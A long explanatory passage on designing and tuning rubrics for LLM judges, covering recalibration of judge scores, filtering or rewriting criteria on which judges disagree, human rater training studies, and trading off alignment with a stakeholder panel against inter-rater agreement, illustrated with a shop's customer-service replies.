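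Shen and colleagues tested two judges on JudgeBench and on PPE, a set of votes by Chatbot Arena users. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge picked the better response.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Model-written, from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
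| Model-written, with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Full method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone made both judges worse on both benchmarks. GPT-4o's 42.9% on JudgeBench is below chance, perhaps because both responses often met the same generic criteria and tied. Showing the model sample responses recovered most of the loss, but the judge still did slightly worse than with no rubric in three of the four columns. Only the full method beat using no rubric in all four.

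Some of GPT-4o's gain on JudgeBench probably came from seeing better answers. Half of the sample responses were by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. When all of them came from GPT-4o, the full method scored 62.3% instead of 73.3%. If a question has a right answer, criteria based on a stronger model's response can reveal it.

The shop can't rely on a stronger model in the same way, because no model has the shop's policy unless someone supplies it. A strong model may make up a deadline more persuasively than a weak one, and the filter would then keep criteria that favour the made-up deadline. However, staff could still use the splitting rule and look for criteria that nearly every reply meets.

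### Weighting criteria by regression

AutoMetrics, Ryan and colleagues' method, learns from ordinary feedback such as ratings or thumbs-ups. By default, a model writes ten single criteria and five fuller rubrics, and the program builds two more judges, one from scored examples and one by tuning a prompt. AutoMetrics can also add suitable measures from a bank of 48 existing ones. It then scores the outputs with up to 30 of these measures and keeps the five that best predict the feedback. It combines those five using partial least squares, a form of regression that works with many overlapping measures and few labels.

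In the simple version that Ryan and colleagues use, each measure's weight is proportional to its correlation with the feedback. If "correct policy" correlates with customers' ratings at 0.4 and "next step" at 0.2, "correct policy" gets twice the weight. Unlike the weights in Recursive Rubric Decomposition, these don't account for overlap between measures, so two nearly identical tone criteria would both get full weight.

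The results stopped improving at about 80 labelled outputs. Kendall's τ with people was 0.33 on thumbs-up ratings of product descriptions, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini using the original human instructions. On travel plans, τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03 with the same model, probably because there were only 37 plans to learn from. With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics had the highest τ on all five tasks, but the values were only 0.15 to 0.38. Ryan and colleagues also found that measures built with one model did worse when a different model applied them, so the shop would have to repeat the process if it changed its judge.

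They also tried the method on an airline's customer-service agent, using 50 simulated tasks. The program selected five measures but dropped two that had negative weights. The remaining three covered compliance with airline policy, membership benefits and when to hand over to a human. Tuning the agent to do well on these three raised its success rate on 25 test tasks from 60% to 72%. Tuning it on the true record of success gave 68%, but 25 tasks are too few to tell whether the two results really differ.

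### When both aims improved

Scores don't record why people gave them. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to infer the missing reasons. A reasoning model scored each output 16 times under the original rubric, and the researchers kept the first chain of reasoning that ended in the same score people had given. A model then condensed this reasoning into step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each score. The method assumes that a model which reaches the human score does so for similar reasons, which won't always be true.

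Four judges from different companies applied the old and new versions to eight scoring tasks, covering stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. With reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the average τ between judges and people rose from 0.316 to 0.361, with gains on every task. Agreement among the judges, measured by the ICC for consistency, rose from 0.580 to 0.621.

The exception was how engaging a short story was, which is highly subjective. Agreement among the judges fell from 0.883 to 0.810, although their τ with people rose from 0.303 to 0.380. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judges had agreed through a shared bias under the vague original rubric, and that the more detailed rubric weakened this bias. They didn't test this explanation, but the rise in τ fits it.

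When gpt-oss-120b supplied the reasoning, agreement among judges on the complexity of stories rose from 0.613 to 0.771, but their correlation with people's judgements (τ) fell from 0.428 to 0.401. Reasoning from DeepSeek raised agreement less, to 0.700, but raised τ to 0.512.

Zhang and colleagues also tested new instructions and new score descriptions separately on three tasks. For the correctness of chatbot replies, new instructions raised τ from 0.354 to 0.374, while new score descriptions raised it only to 0.359. For the factual consistency of summaries, new score descriptions helped more. They explain that the correctness rubric had lacked a procedure, while the consistency rubric had lacked a detailed scale. The shop's policy criterion similarly lacked an instruction for the judge to check the order date.

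### When models write their own criteria

Language models are good at naming plausible criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write criteria for four tasks and then apply them, a procedure called GER-Eval. Most of the criteria overlapped with the human ones, and each model usually scored fairly consistently with its own criteria, with or without examples.

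Other models that applied Llama's criteria to dialogue agreed well, with ICCs of 0.73 to 0.81, but no criterion from Llama or GPT-4o reached 0.2 on biomedical summaries. Better criteria might not have solved the problem, because even with the human rubric and no examples, GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.14 on the biomedical summaries, compared with 0.81 on dialogue. The judges may have lacked the knowledge to check the summaries, though each task had only 50 outputs.

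A model can write better criteria if it is given what experts wrote for similar cases. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations. An LLM judge scored a physician's response to each conversation twice, once with the model's rubric and once with the physicians' original rubric. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when the model was given only the conversation, 0.466 when it was also given 20 random examples of physicians' rubrics, and 0.545 when those examples came from similar conversations.

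The rubrics written without examples were generic, and some gave points the wrong sign. One deducted five points if a response "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", which penalises safe behaviour. Errors like this may help explain why the physicians' responses averaged −0.035 under these rubrics and 0.366 under the originals. Adding examples from similar conversations raised the average to 0.408 and reduced the share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56% to 41%, but it also made the rubrics more repetitive.

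If the shop starts selling furniture, it could give a model the panel's criteria for electronics and ask it for a first draft of criteria for furniture. Staff would then need to remove duplicates and check that good behaviour earns points.

### Recalibrating the scores

If the judge ranks replies as the panel does but is always a point harsher, the shop can leave the rubric alone and recalibrate, which means converting the judge's scores to the panel's scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* used the simplest form, subtracting each judge's average offset. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a more flexible method for three LLM judges that scored about a point lower than expert panels on a five-point scale. The researchers used 330 panel scores to fit an isotonic regression for each judge, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the judge's score rises,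 and then applied these curves to more than 10,000 evaluations.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, recommend matching the two distributions of scores:

new score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ gives the score at the same point in the human distribution. If 40% of the judge's tone scores are 2 or lower and 40% of the panel's are 3 or lower, a 2 from the judge becomes a 3.

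In a comparison of 17 methods on five datasets, 14 significantly reduced the error. The rank correlation with people didn't change: the median Spearman correlation was 0.494 and τ-b was 0.450 both before and after. If a conversion never gives a lower result for a higher judge score, it can't move a reply above one that the judge scored higher.

For example, under the old wording, the judge passed 36 of the shop's 50 checking replies and the panel passed 30. The panel agreed with 78% of the judge's passes and passed 14% of the replies the judge failed. Applying those rates to the judge's marks gives the right total of 30 passes, but the shop still wouldn't know which eight of the judge's passes the panel had failed.

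An LLM judge can be right on average and still be nearly useless for predicting individual ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges' scores with workers' ratings. Recalibration reduced the average bias to 0.003 or less, but the recalibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. They also clustered around the average, so counting scores of 7 or more misstated the share of acceptable outputs by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Directly estimating the probability of acceptance corrected the overall share, but so did using a constant that ignored the judge's scores.

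The method should suit the amount of data. Mukherjee and colleagues found linear rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple linear correction was better than a flexible curve with 100 pairs of judge and reference scores, but the curve was better with 1,500.

### Rewrite or recalibrate?

To choose a fix, the shop can check the rank correlation and the average gap between the judge's scores and the panel's on its development set, then read the cases the judge got wrong.

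| What staff find | Repair |
|---|---|
| The order is right, but the judge is harsher or uses less of the scale | Recalibrate |
| The order is wrong, and the errors share a cause that the rubric could address | Rewrite the criterion |
| The order is wrong because the judge favours something measurable, such as length | Rewrite, or include that feature in the recalibration |
| The errors have no clear pattern | Check the panel's own consistency and what information the judge has, or try another judge |

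Adding a feature such as response length to the correction can change how responses rank, because two responses with the same judge score can then get different corrected scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that including length improved the ranking, since LLM judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality.

The shop doesn't need recalibration if it only wants to pick the better of two replies, because recalibration won't change the judge's choice unless it uses such a feature. Recalibration also doesn't help people who apply the same rubric. If the judge is harsh because of something in its instructions, rewriting them is better, since anyone who reads the rubric can then see the standard behind the scores. In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, for instance, the judges' instructions were stricter than the standard the experts applied.

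If the shop needs to both rewrite the rubric and recalibrate the judge's scores, it should rewrite first. New wording changes how the judge spreads its scores, so staff would have to refit any earlier recalibration.

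## Tuning a rubric to raise agreement

Even after the shop has tuned its rubric to the panel, raters may still interpret it differently. One contractor marks a curt reply "met" for tone and another marks it "partly met", or three LLM judges split over what counts as a "next step". Human raters usually deal with this by training together. For LLM judges, researchers have tried dropping or rewriting the criteria on which the judges disagree.

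### How people do it

A typical round of training goes like this:

1. Raters read the rubric together and study anchor examples, which are outputs with known scores.
2. Each rater scores a small batch alone.
3. The raters meet and discuss the outputs on which they split.
4. Someone rewords the rubric, or adds a note on how to treat such cases.
5. The raters score a new batch under the new wording. They repeat the round until they agree well enough.

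In *Does the Medium Matter?*, five medical teachers used a published rubric to score students' reflective writing. They scored 2 pieces, then two batches of 10, and met three times. They recorded how to apply each score in a shared document and asked the rubric's creators to clarify some definitions. Training ended when the ICC for the total score reached 0.80.

An ICC from ten replies is imprecise, so if the shop's raters stop the first time it reaches the target, they may have reached it by chance. Grading another batch that nobody has discussed gives a fairer estimate of their agreement than regrading the discussed replies, since the raters will remember what they decided.

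What raters learn depends on the anchor examples. *Teaching raters to see* (2026) describes frame-of-reference training, in which raters compare examples of different quality, practise scoring, get feedback and discuss their reasons, with the aim of aligning them with a shared standard. At the shop, contractors could compare "No. The limit is 30 days" with "I'm sorry, but the 30-day limit has passed" and discuss why only the second earns the point for tone. The panel should score the anchors, because otherwise the contractors may settle on a standard the panel doesn't share.

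Written descriptions are not always enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* (2021) gave search-dog handlers a list of benchmarks for each score, and at least some of them needed more help. In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), an experiment on training grant reviewers, people who watched a training video knew the correct meaning of the scale's values 74% of the time, compared with 35% for those who didn't. Some disagreement among untrained raters may therefore come from not knowing the scale, which rewording the criteria won't fix.

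### What education research found

Education researchers often cite a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby for the claim that rubrics make scoring more reliable. Later reviews put more weight on training. *A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) looked at 20 studies and found mixed results. In one, 25 raters in groups of five used a rubric to score 75 pieces of student work, and κ was only 0.41. In another, raters scored medical graduates' notes on patients. Disagreement between raters made up 76% of the variance in a pilot, so the testers doubled the length of training. The figure fell to 12% in the main study, though other things may also have changed. Reliability was still only moderate, at 0.71 for ranking candidates and 0.65 for their absolute scores.

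Reddy and Andrade conclude that raters need enough training to reach acceptable agreement. However, more than half of the studies they reviewed lacked robust methods, and only four papers discussed whether the rubrics were valid. In one of those four, a university took another university's rubric for literature reviews, written for students finishing their theses, and used it to score students who were just starting. Its raters consistently gave higher scores than the other university's raters did. Practice at applying the rubric wouldn't have fixed this validity problem, which came from what the rubric expected of students.

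Lovorn and Rezaei (2011), in *Assessing the Assessment*, tested rater training with two essays on globalisation. The first was well written but didn't properly answer the question and cited no sources. The second answered the question and cited sources, but contained 20 planted errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Untrained raters each graded one essay, first without a rubric and then with one. In all four groups, the rubric increased the spread of scores. Among education students grading the first essay, the standard deviation rose from 10.5 to 15.1 points out of 100.

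The researchers then ran a two-hour workshop for 55 teachers, who learned how to build and use rubrics and what tends to bias raters. Afterwards, each teacher graded one of the same essays with the same rubric.

| Essay | Raters | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well written, misses the question | Untrained | 68.2 | 16.0 |
| | Trained | 67.3 | 10.7 |
| Full of errors, answers the question | Untrained | 58.8 | 14.9 |
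| | Trained | 83.1 | 9.5 |

Training reduced the spread of scores for both essays. Trained raters also ranked the essays correctly, whereas untrained raters had preferred the one that missed the question. But the trained raters still gave that essay 67 points, which surprised the researchers. They gave it an average of 3.8 out of 15 for citing sources, although it cited none. The rubric's weights, which training can't correct, also contributed to the high score. They allowed up to 35 points for organisation and mechanics, and the essay deserved most of those.

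This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the trained raters were all teachers, the untrained ones included business students, and people weren't randomly assigned to training. Still, the gain is consistent with results elsewhere. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* (2024), training raised the ICC among people rating doctors' teaching from 0.04 to 0.64, and exact agreement with an expert's ratings improved by 36%.

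Other trials found no clear benefit. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (2020) describes a trial in which a video about common rating errors didn't improve reliability among eight surgeons rating a simple knot-tying task. Reliability was 0.80 without the video, so there was little room for improvement. In another trial, 44 surgeons took either a short or an immersive course. Those who took the short course matched an expert consensus 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the immersive course, a difference that could be due to chance. Both trials were too small to rule out a useful effect. *Guidelines* (2017), which gives advice on observing medical trainees, says that training can reduce the differences between observers but not eliminate them, because people bring habits from their own years of practice.

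A team that wants more agreement could ask raters to judge less. In *Interrater reliability without external control*, Lind Pantzare reports broad support for using narrower tasks and closely specified rubrics to raise agreement, but warns that narrow tasks may leave out skills that need a more complex assessment. As an extreme example, raters can easily agree on whether an output "contains a greeting", but that criterion leaves out most of what makes the output good or bad.

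### Dropping criteria on which judges disagree

LLM judges can show which criteria divide them without holding a meeting. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, collect marks from several judges and use them to decide which criteria to keep. Their filter needs no human labels:

1. Three or more judges mark a set of outputs on every criterion.
2. For each criterion, a program counts the outputs on which all the judges gave the same mark.
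3. The program uses this count to estimate how often the judges would be unanimous on further outputs.
4. It drops every criterion whose estimate is below a threshold, which is 0.80 in the strictest setting.
5. For the remaining criteria, the judges' majority vote becomes the mark.

The estimate in step 3 is

(1 + agreed) / (2 + total)

where "agreed" is the number of unanimous outputs and "total" is the number of outputs marked. Statisticians call this a posterior mean. It starts from the assumption that every rate of unanimity between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to the data. If the judges are unanimous on 18 of 20 replies, the estimate is 19/22 = 0.86. If they are unanimous on 3 of 3, it is 4/5 = 0.80, which only just passes. A perfect record on two replies gives 0.75 and fails, because two replies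 are too little evidence.

An earlier method kept a criterion only if the judges were unanimous on every output. Suppose three judges each make an independent error on 5% of pass/fail marks, and each of ten AI systems produces one output. The judges agree on an output if all three are right or all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.8575. They agree on all ten with a probability of 0.8575¹⁰, so the method keeps only about 21% of the criteria. With 20 systems, it keeps fewer than 5%. The criteria in this example are all equally good, so chance alone determines which ones the method keeps.

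With the posterior mean, a criterion needs unanimity on 9 of the 10 outputs, and about 57% of the criteria would pass. With 100 outputs, more than 90% would pass. More data therefore makes a good criterion more likely to survive with the posterior mean, but less likely under the unanimity rule. Because real criteria vary in difficulty, the unanimity rule removes slightly fewer of them than the formula predicts for larger numbers of systems. Among 843 criteria for financial reports, 27% survived with ten systems and 25% with twelve.

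Chen, Sun and colleagues tested the filter against human labels on JudgmentBench, a benchmark of legal tasks. κ between the judges' majority vote and the human labels was 0.604 with no filter, 0.661 with a threshold of 0.50 and 0.743 with a threshold of 0.80. They don't report how many criteria the filter dropped on this benchmark. On two sets of financial tasks, it dropped more than half of the criteria, keeping 286 of 624 in one and 81 of 195 in the other. κ rose to 0.97 on both, but the reference labels came from a language model, so those results are weak evidence of agreement with people.

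The rise in κ on JudgmentBench is large, but the values before and after filtering cover different criteria. Filtering removes the criteria on which judges tended to split and leaves their other marks unchanged. How often the judges agreed on a criterion was also only weakly correlated (0.127) with how well they matched people on it. For the financial tasks, where the judges were compared with machine-made labels, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.59.

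The filter also doesn't correct for chance agreement. Three judges that each passed 95% of replies at random would be unanimous on about 86% of them, so a criterion that nearly every reply meets, such as "Contains a greeting", can easily survive even if no judge applies it carefully. *CalibratedRubric* has a separate step that favours criteria which distinguish strong AI systems from weak ones, and it gives no credit to criteria on which every system gets the same mark. The shop would need a similar check. It would also need a third judge, because with only two the filter has no independent signal of which criteria are reliable. On the two benchmarks that had only two judges, the filter brought no additional gain.

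### Rewriting the contested criteria

Han and Kim kept the contested criteria and tried to make them clearer, again without human labels. Their editor, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric into single clauses, except for HealthBench, whose 34 criteria they used unchanged. Five judges (three Claude models of different sizes, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) then marked a development set on every clause and gave short reasons. A program ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed, and selected at most half of the clauses in each rubric and no more than five.

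The editor rewrote each selected clause once, given the outputs on which the judges had split and the judges' reasons. If the development set contained both outputs that all five judges passed and outputs that all five failed, the program attached up to two pairs of them as examples. The procedure could also use code for simple checks, but the editor found no clause that suited any of the available checks.

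The researchers compared six versions of the rubrics:

- the original
- a published judging method
- a single rewrite of the whole rubric, made without information about disagreement
- the original as a list of clauses
- the list with the contested clauses edited
- the list with the same number of other clauses edited, chosen at random

The last version is a control for whether editing any clauses would have worked as well. Its editor had the same instructions and rule for adding examples, and each of the two edited versions changed 23 clauses.

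The outputs came from SummEval (news summaries rated by experts), HealthBench and USR (replies in conversations, rated by annotators). In the table, α is agreement among the five judges. The human columns show how closely the judges' combined score matches people's judgements, measured by Kendall's τ for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR.

| Rubric | SummEval α | SummEval human | HealthBench α | HealthBench human | USR α | USR human |
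|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Published method | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| Single rewrite | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| List of clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Contested clauses edited | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Random clauses edited | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |

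Before the main run, Han and Kim decided to count a change in α as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. On SummEval, editing the contested clauses raised α by 0.069 over the original (interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 over the control. So the judges' disagreements did help identify where editing would raise their agreement with each other. Their agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

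The effect did not meet the criterion on either of the other datasets. On USR, α rose by 0.027. On HealthBench, it fell by 0.012. Agreement with physicians also fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The HealthBench test was weak because only 5 of the 34 criteria changed, and they applied to just 15% of the cases. USR may have had less room for improvement, since the judges already agreed well on several of its qualities.

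The researchers' explanation for the SummEval result is that the editor didn't know which reading of an ambiguous clause the experts had in mind. The judges' reasons can reveal both readings, but not which one the experts meant, so the editor picks one and the judges all follow it. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that judges can share a view that people don't. On all three datasets, agreement with people was also slightly lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing random ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

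### How much a null result proves

Han and Kim did not run an equivalence test, which would have checked whether any effect was too small to matter. Their interval for SummEval includes both a small gain and a small loss in agreement with experts.

We should also expect only a small gain, because the researchers compared the experts with the average of five judges, and averaging had already removed much of the noise. If we treat α as the reliability of one judge, the average had a reliability of about 0.87 before the edits and 0.90 after them. By the attenuation formula, that increase would raise a correlation of 0.50 by less than 0.01, assuming the edits left the judges' shared opinion as close to the experts' as before. The study couldn't have detected such a small change, but it does show that the extra agreement brought no large benefit.

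The edits may also suit some judges better than others. Three of the five judges came from the same company as the editor and may read its wording in the same way. On SummEval, the two larger Claude models became less consistent between runs after the edits, although the panel as a whole agreed more. The editor had only one attempt at each clause, so further rounds might have given better or worse results.

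Before the main experiment, two models misgraded a test response on a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the response does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also recorded it as met, without giving a reason. The shop can avoid this kind of mistake by wording each criterion so that "met" describes something the reply does.

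### Why filtering seemed to work better

Filtering raised agreement with people in one study and rewriting didn't in the other, but the two results measure different things. Suppose the shop's judge matches the panel on 90% of marks for each of three criteria and on 60% of marks for tone. If staff drop tone, average agreement rises from 82.5% to 90% without the judge changing any marks. Rewriting can raise agreement only by moving the judges' scores closer to the experts' ratings, because those ratings still cover everything they covered before.

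The studies also used different material and statistics. *CalibratedRubric* used κ to compare individual marks on legal work with human labels, while the SummEval result concerns how judges ranked news summaries. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same outputs and check the total scores against people's overall judgements. A filter that had only removed difficult questions would then show little gain.

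Such a test would also show whether the filter had removed something important. Judges can disagree about a criterion because it is badly worded or because it requires judgement, and stakeholders may care most about the second kind. In the earlier example with two replies, customers preferred the charming reply B because of its tone. If the shop dropped tone because its judges disagreed about it, the judges would agree more, but the accurate, curt reply A would win by 0.9 to 0.5. Filtering can also remove high-risk criteria. In one set of high-risk tasks, a stricter filter that Chen, Sun and colleagues used for comparison removed every criterion.

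Filtering is still reasonable when a rubric has hundreds of machine-written criteria and many of them overlap. With four criteria, the shop should drop one only if the panel agrees that it doesn't matter.

### Letting the panel decide what a criterion means

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to the human raters to decide what those criteria should mean. They didn't test this combination, but it fits the results of Zhang, Gao and colleagues, whose rubric edits drew on human scores and on average raised agreement both among judges and between judges and humans.

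For example, three judges might mark 40 of the shop's development replies and disagree about "next step" on 14 of them. The filter's estimate would be 27/42 = 0.64, so it would drop the criterion. Suppose staff read the judges' reasons before dropping it and find that the 14 replies all say something like "You could contact the manufacturer". One judge accepts this as something the customer can do, and another wants contact details or a warranty period. An editor could write a clear criterion for either reading.

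Staff therefore show the 14 replies to the panel, without the judges' marks, and ask whether each one tells the customer something useful to do. If the panel says yes to 12, staff add to the rubric that naming whom to contact is enough. If it says no to 12, they add that the reply must also say how to contact them. If the panel splits evenly, staff take the question to the stakeholders.

The panel should also judge some of the 26 replies on which the judges agreed, in case the judges all misread the criterion in the same way. Finally, the judges score fresh replies under the new wording, and staff check how well the judges agree with the panel and with one another.

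## Balancing stakeholder alignment against agreement

After a few rounds of tuning, the shop will have several versions of its rubric, and the one that best matches the panel may not be the one on which raters agree most. Suppose staff are choosing between three ways of wording the whole rubric:

| Version | Alignment (correlation with the panel) | Agreement (α among judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Open wording | 0.60 | 0.50 |
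| Worked examples | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Checklist | 0.48 | 0.80 |

### Three ways to state the problem

Staff could maximise a weighted sum of the two aims:

w × alignment(r) + (1 − w) × agreement(r)

Here r is a version of the rubric, and w is the weight on stakeholder alignment. With equal weights, the checklist scores highest, at 0.64. With w = 0.8, open wording scores highest, at 0.58. The version with worked examples doesn't score highest at any weight, because on a graph of the two aims it lies below the straight line between the other two. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) explains that weighted sums miss any option in this position, even though staff may prefer it as a compromise.

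A weight also hides an exchange rate. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe LLM judges at Netflix that check short messages explaining why the service recommends a title. The team tunes each judge's rubric to maximise

3 × (bad messages rejected) + (good messages passed) + (bad messages rejected for the right reason)

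Each term is a share between 0 and 1, and all three measure how well the judge matches people. Rejecting bad messages gets the most weight because viewers see a bad message if the judge accepts it, while the system only revises or drops a good message that the judge rejects.

Even a weight of 3 can allow many good messages to be rejected. If 5% of messages were bad, 1,000 messages would include 50 bad ones and 950 good ones. Without the formula's third term, each extra bad message caught would then offset up to 57 extra rejections of good messages (3 × 950 / 50). Netflix may be able to tolerate that, since it can show a title without a message. The shop has to answer its customers, so it should do this calculation for its own mail before copying the weights.

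Instead of choosing weights, staff could set a floor on one aim and maximise the other:

maximise alignment(r), subject to agreement(r) ≥ c

With a floor of c = 0.6, worked examples are the best choice. Trying many floors traces the whole frontier, including its dents, according to *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026). However, a floor rejects a version that narrowly misses it and gives no credit for exceeding it. If two versions tie on the main aim, staff also need to compare them on the other aim, or they may pick the worse one.

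Finally, staff could report the whole Pareto frontier. A version r is on the frontier if no other available version r′ has

alignment(r′) ≥ alignment(r) and agreement(r′) ≥ agreement(r)

with at least one of the two strictly greater. All three versions in the table qualify. The frontier shows what each choice would cost, but somebody still has to choose. It also treats the measurements as exact, so a version may owe its place to luck, and it can only include versions that staff have tried. Pan and colleagues want evaluators to declare any trade-off that a rubric leaves open. Staff should do the same when they pick a version from the frontier.

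### Which aim should be the floor?

One argument for setting a minimum for agreement is that increasing agreement has diminishing returns. By the attenuation formula, raising the reliability of scores from 0.4 to 0.6 increases their expected correlation with the panel by 22%, provided the scores still measure the same thing. Raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the correlation by only 6%.

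Maximising agreement is also risky. Staff can always raise it by adding an easy-to-judge criterion like "contains a greeting", and even sensible edits to the rubric may improve nothing else, as Han and Kim found with news summaries. If the target is a minimum level of agreement, staff have no reason to keep raising it once they reach that level.

Staff could also do the opposite, ruling out versions that don't match the panel well enough and then using agreement to choose among the rest. Consistent scores for the wrong quality are useless, so perhaps staff should first check that a rubric measures the right one. Panel judgements are also scarce. If staff compare 20 versions on 50 judged replies, the version with the best alignment may have scored best by chance. Staff can measure agreement more precisely because judges can mark thousands of replies that the panel has never seen.

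Requiring a high minimum level of agreement between raters can also exclude criteria that require judgement, as Moss warned. Mislevy accepted that evidence can be credible without high correlations between raters. The shop can avoid some of the problem by applying the minimum to the score it will use. If it averages three judges' scores, the average can be reliable enough even when a single judge's score isn't.

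For most rubrics, it seems better to require a modest level of agreement between raters and then aim for alignment with stakeholders, because alignment is the purpose of the scores. When several versions match the panel about equally well, staff should choose the one with the most agreement. They still need to compare the scores with people's judgements, even when raters agree enough. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen and colleagues report that judges gave positive marks in 55.6% to 62.9% of cases on legal tasks, compared with 47.1% for people. Dropping criteria on which the judges disagreed didn't fully remove that leniency.

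### How PReMISE finds and audits criteria

*PReMISE* provides the most detailed figures on both aims. Roy and colleagues used four datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and Arena-Expert-5K, the expert part of Chatbot Arena. For 1,000 pairs from each dataset, a model listed 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses differed.

A program then grouped similar criteria, and a model rewrote each group as a single criterion. The model could merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. On UltraFeedback, this reduced a pool of 3,151 criteria to 711. Forty of those each came from at least ten of the original criteria, and the program chose a varied set of 20 from them. Under one of the 20, a response should base all its claims on reported evidence or established mechanisms.

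The audit has four parts, which work for any rubric:

- **Structure:** three LLM judges check whether each criterion is clear, consistent, limited to one behaviour and possible to assess from the response.
- **Reliability:** the audit measures α among three judges, how often one judge's verdict changes between runs, and whether paraphrasing a criterion changes the results.
- **Preference fit:** it measures how many criteria apply to a typical prompt, how many distinct qualities they capture, and how often a judge using them picks the response that people preferred.
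- **Robustness:** it measures how often a response written to exploit a criterion gets a high score.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six sources: PReMISE, four that derive criteria from preferences (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ), and AgentEval, which derives them from a description of the task. No source was best on every measure.

### What the preference repair gained

The discovered criteria often measure differences that people don't care about. For example, the responses in many pairs may differ in length, but people prefer the longer one only about half the time. The first of two repairs therefore keeps a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher on it. Judges using the repaired rubrics picked the preferred response 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%, but agreement (α) fell from 0.531 to 0.499.

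The table lists all the rubrics in order of agreement. "Accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the response people preferred.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (α) | Accuracy | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| PReMISE as discovered | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, exploit repair with a floor on reliability | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |
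| AutoRule | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| PReMISE, preference repair | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, exploit repair without a floor | 0.488 | 64.8% | 29.9% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |

A rubric is on the frontier for agreement and accuracy if it is more accurate than every rubric above it in the table. AgentEval, PReMISE after preference repair, and Auto-Rubric meet this condition. Their accuracy differs by only half a point, while α ranges from 0.582 to 0.319.

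The choice among these three depends on how accuracy and α are combined. In a weighted sum, AgentEval is the best choice if an extra 0.1 of α is worth more than about 0.48 percentage points of accuracy. PReMISE is best if that increase is worth between 0.06 and 0.48 points, and Auto-Rubric is best if it is worth less than 0.06. Adding α to accuracy expressed as a decimal treats 0.1 of α as worth ten points, so AgentEval comes out well ahead.

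If α must be at least 0.45, PReMISE after preference repair is the best choice. If α must be at least 0.50, PReMISE falls short by 0.001, and AgentEval and AutoRule tie for the highest accuracy among the methods that qualify. AgentEval is then the better choice because its α is higher.

### Reading the table with care

The table's α values come from one panel of judges (DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-235B) and its accuracy figures from another (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B). The table therefore doesn't show the trade-off for any one panel, and a team that used a single panel for both measures might find a different frontier.

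The average for Auto-Rubric also leaves out HelpSteer3, for which the paper gives no α. On the other three datasets, the average α is 0.319 for Auto-Rubric, 0.474 for PReMISE after preference repair and 0.544 for AgentEval. The three methods stay in the same order, but the gaps between them are smaller.

Averages across datasets can also hide a different result on one of them. AgentEval is on the frontier overall, but not on the expert questions in Arena-Expert-5K, where PReMISE after preference repair had both higher α (0.267 against 0.259) and higher accuracy (about 59.5% against 57.9%). The shop should therefore draw its frontier using results from its own mail.

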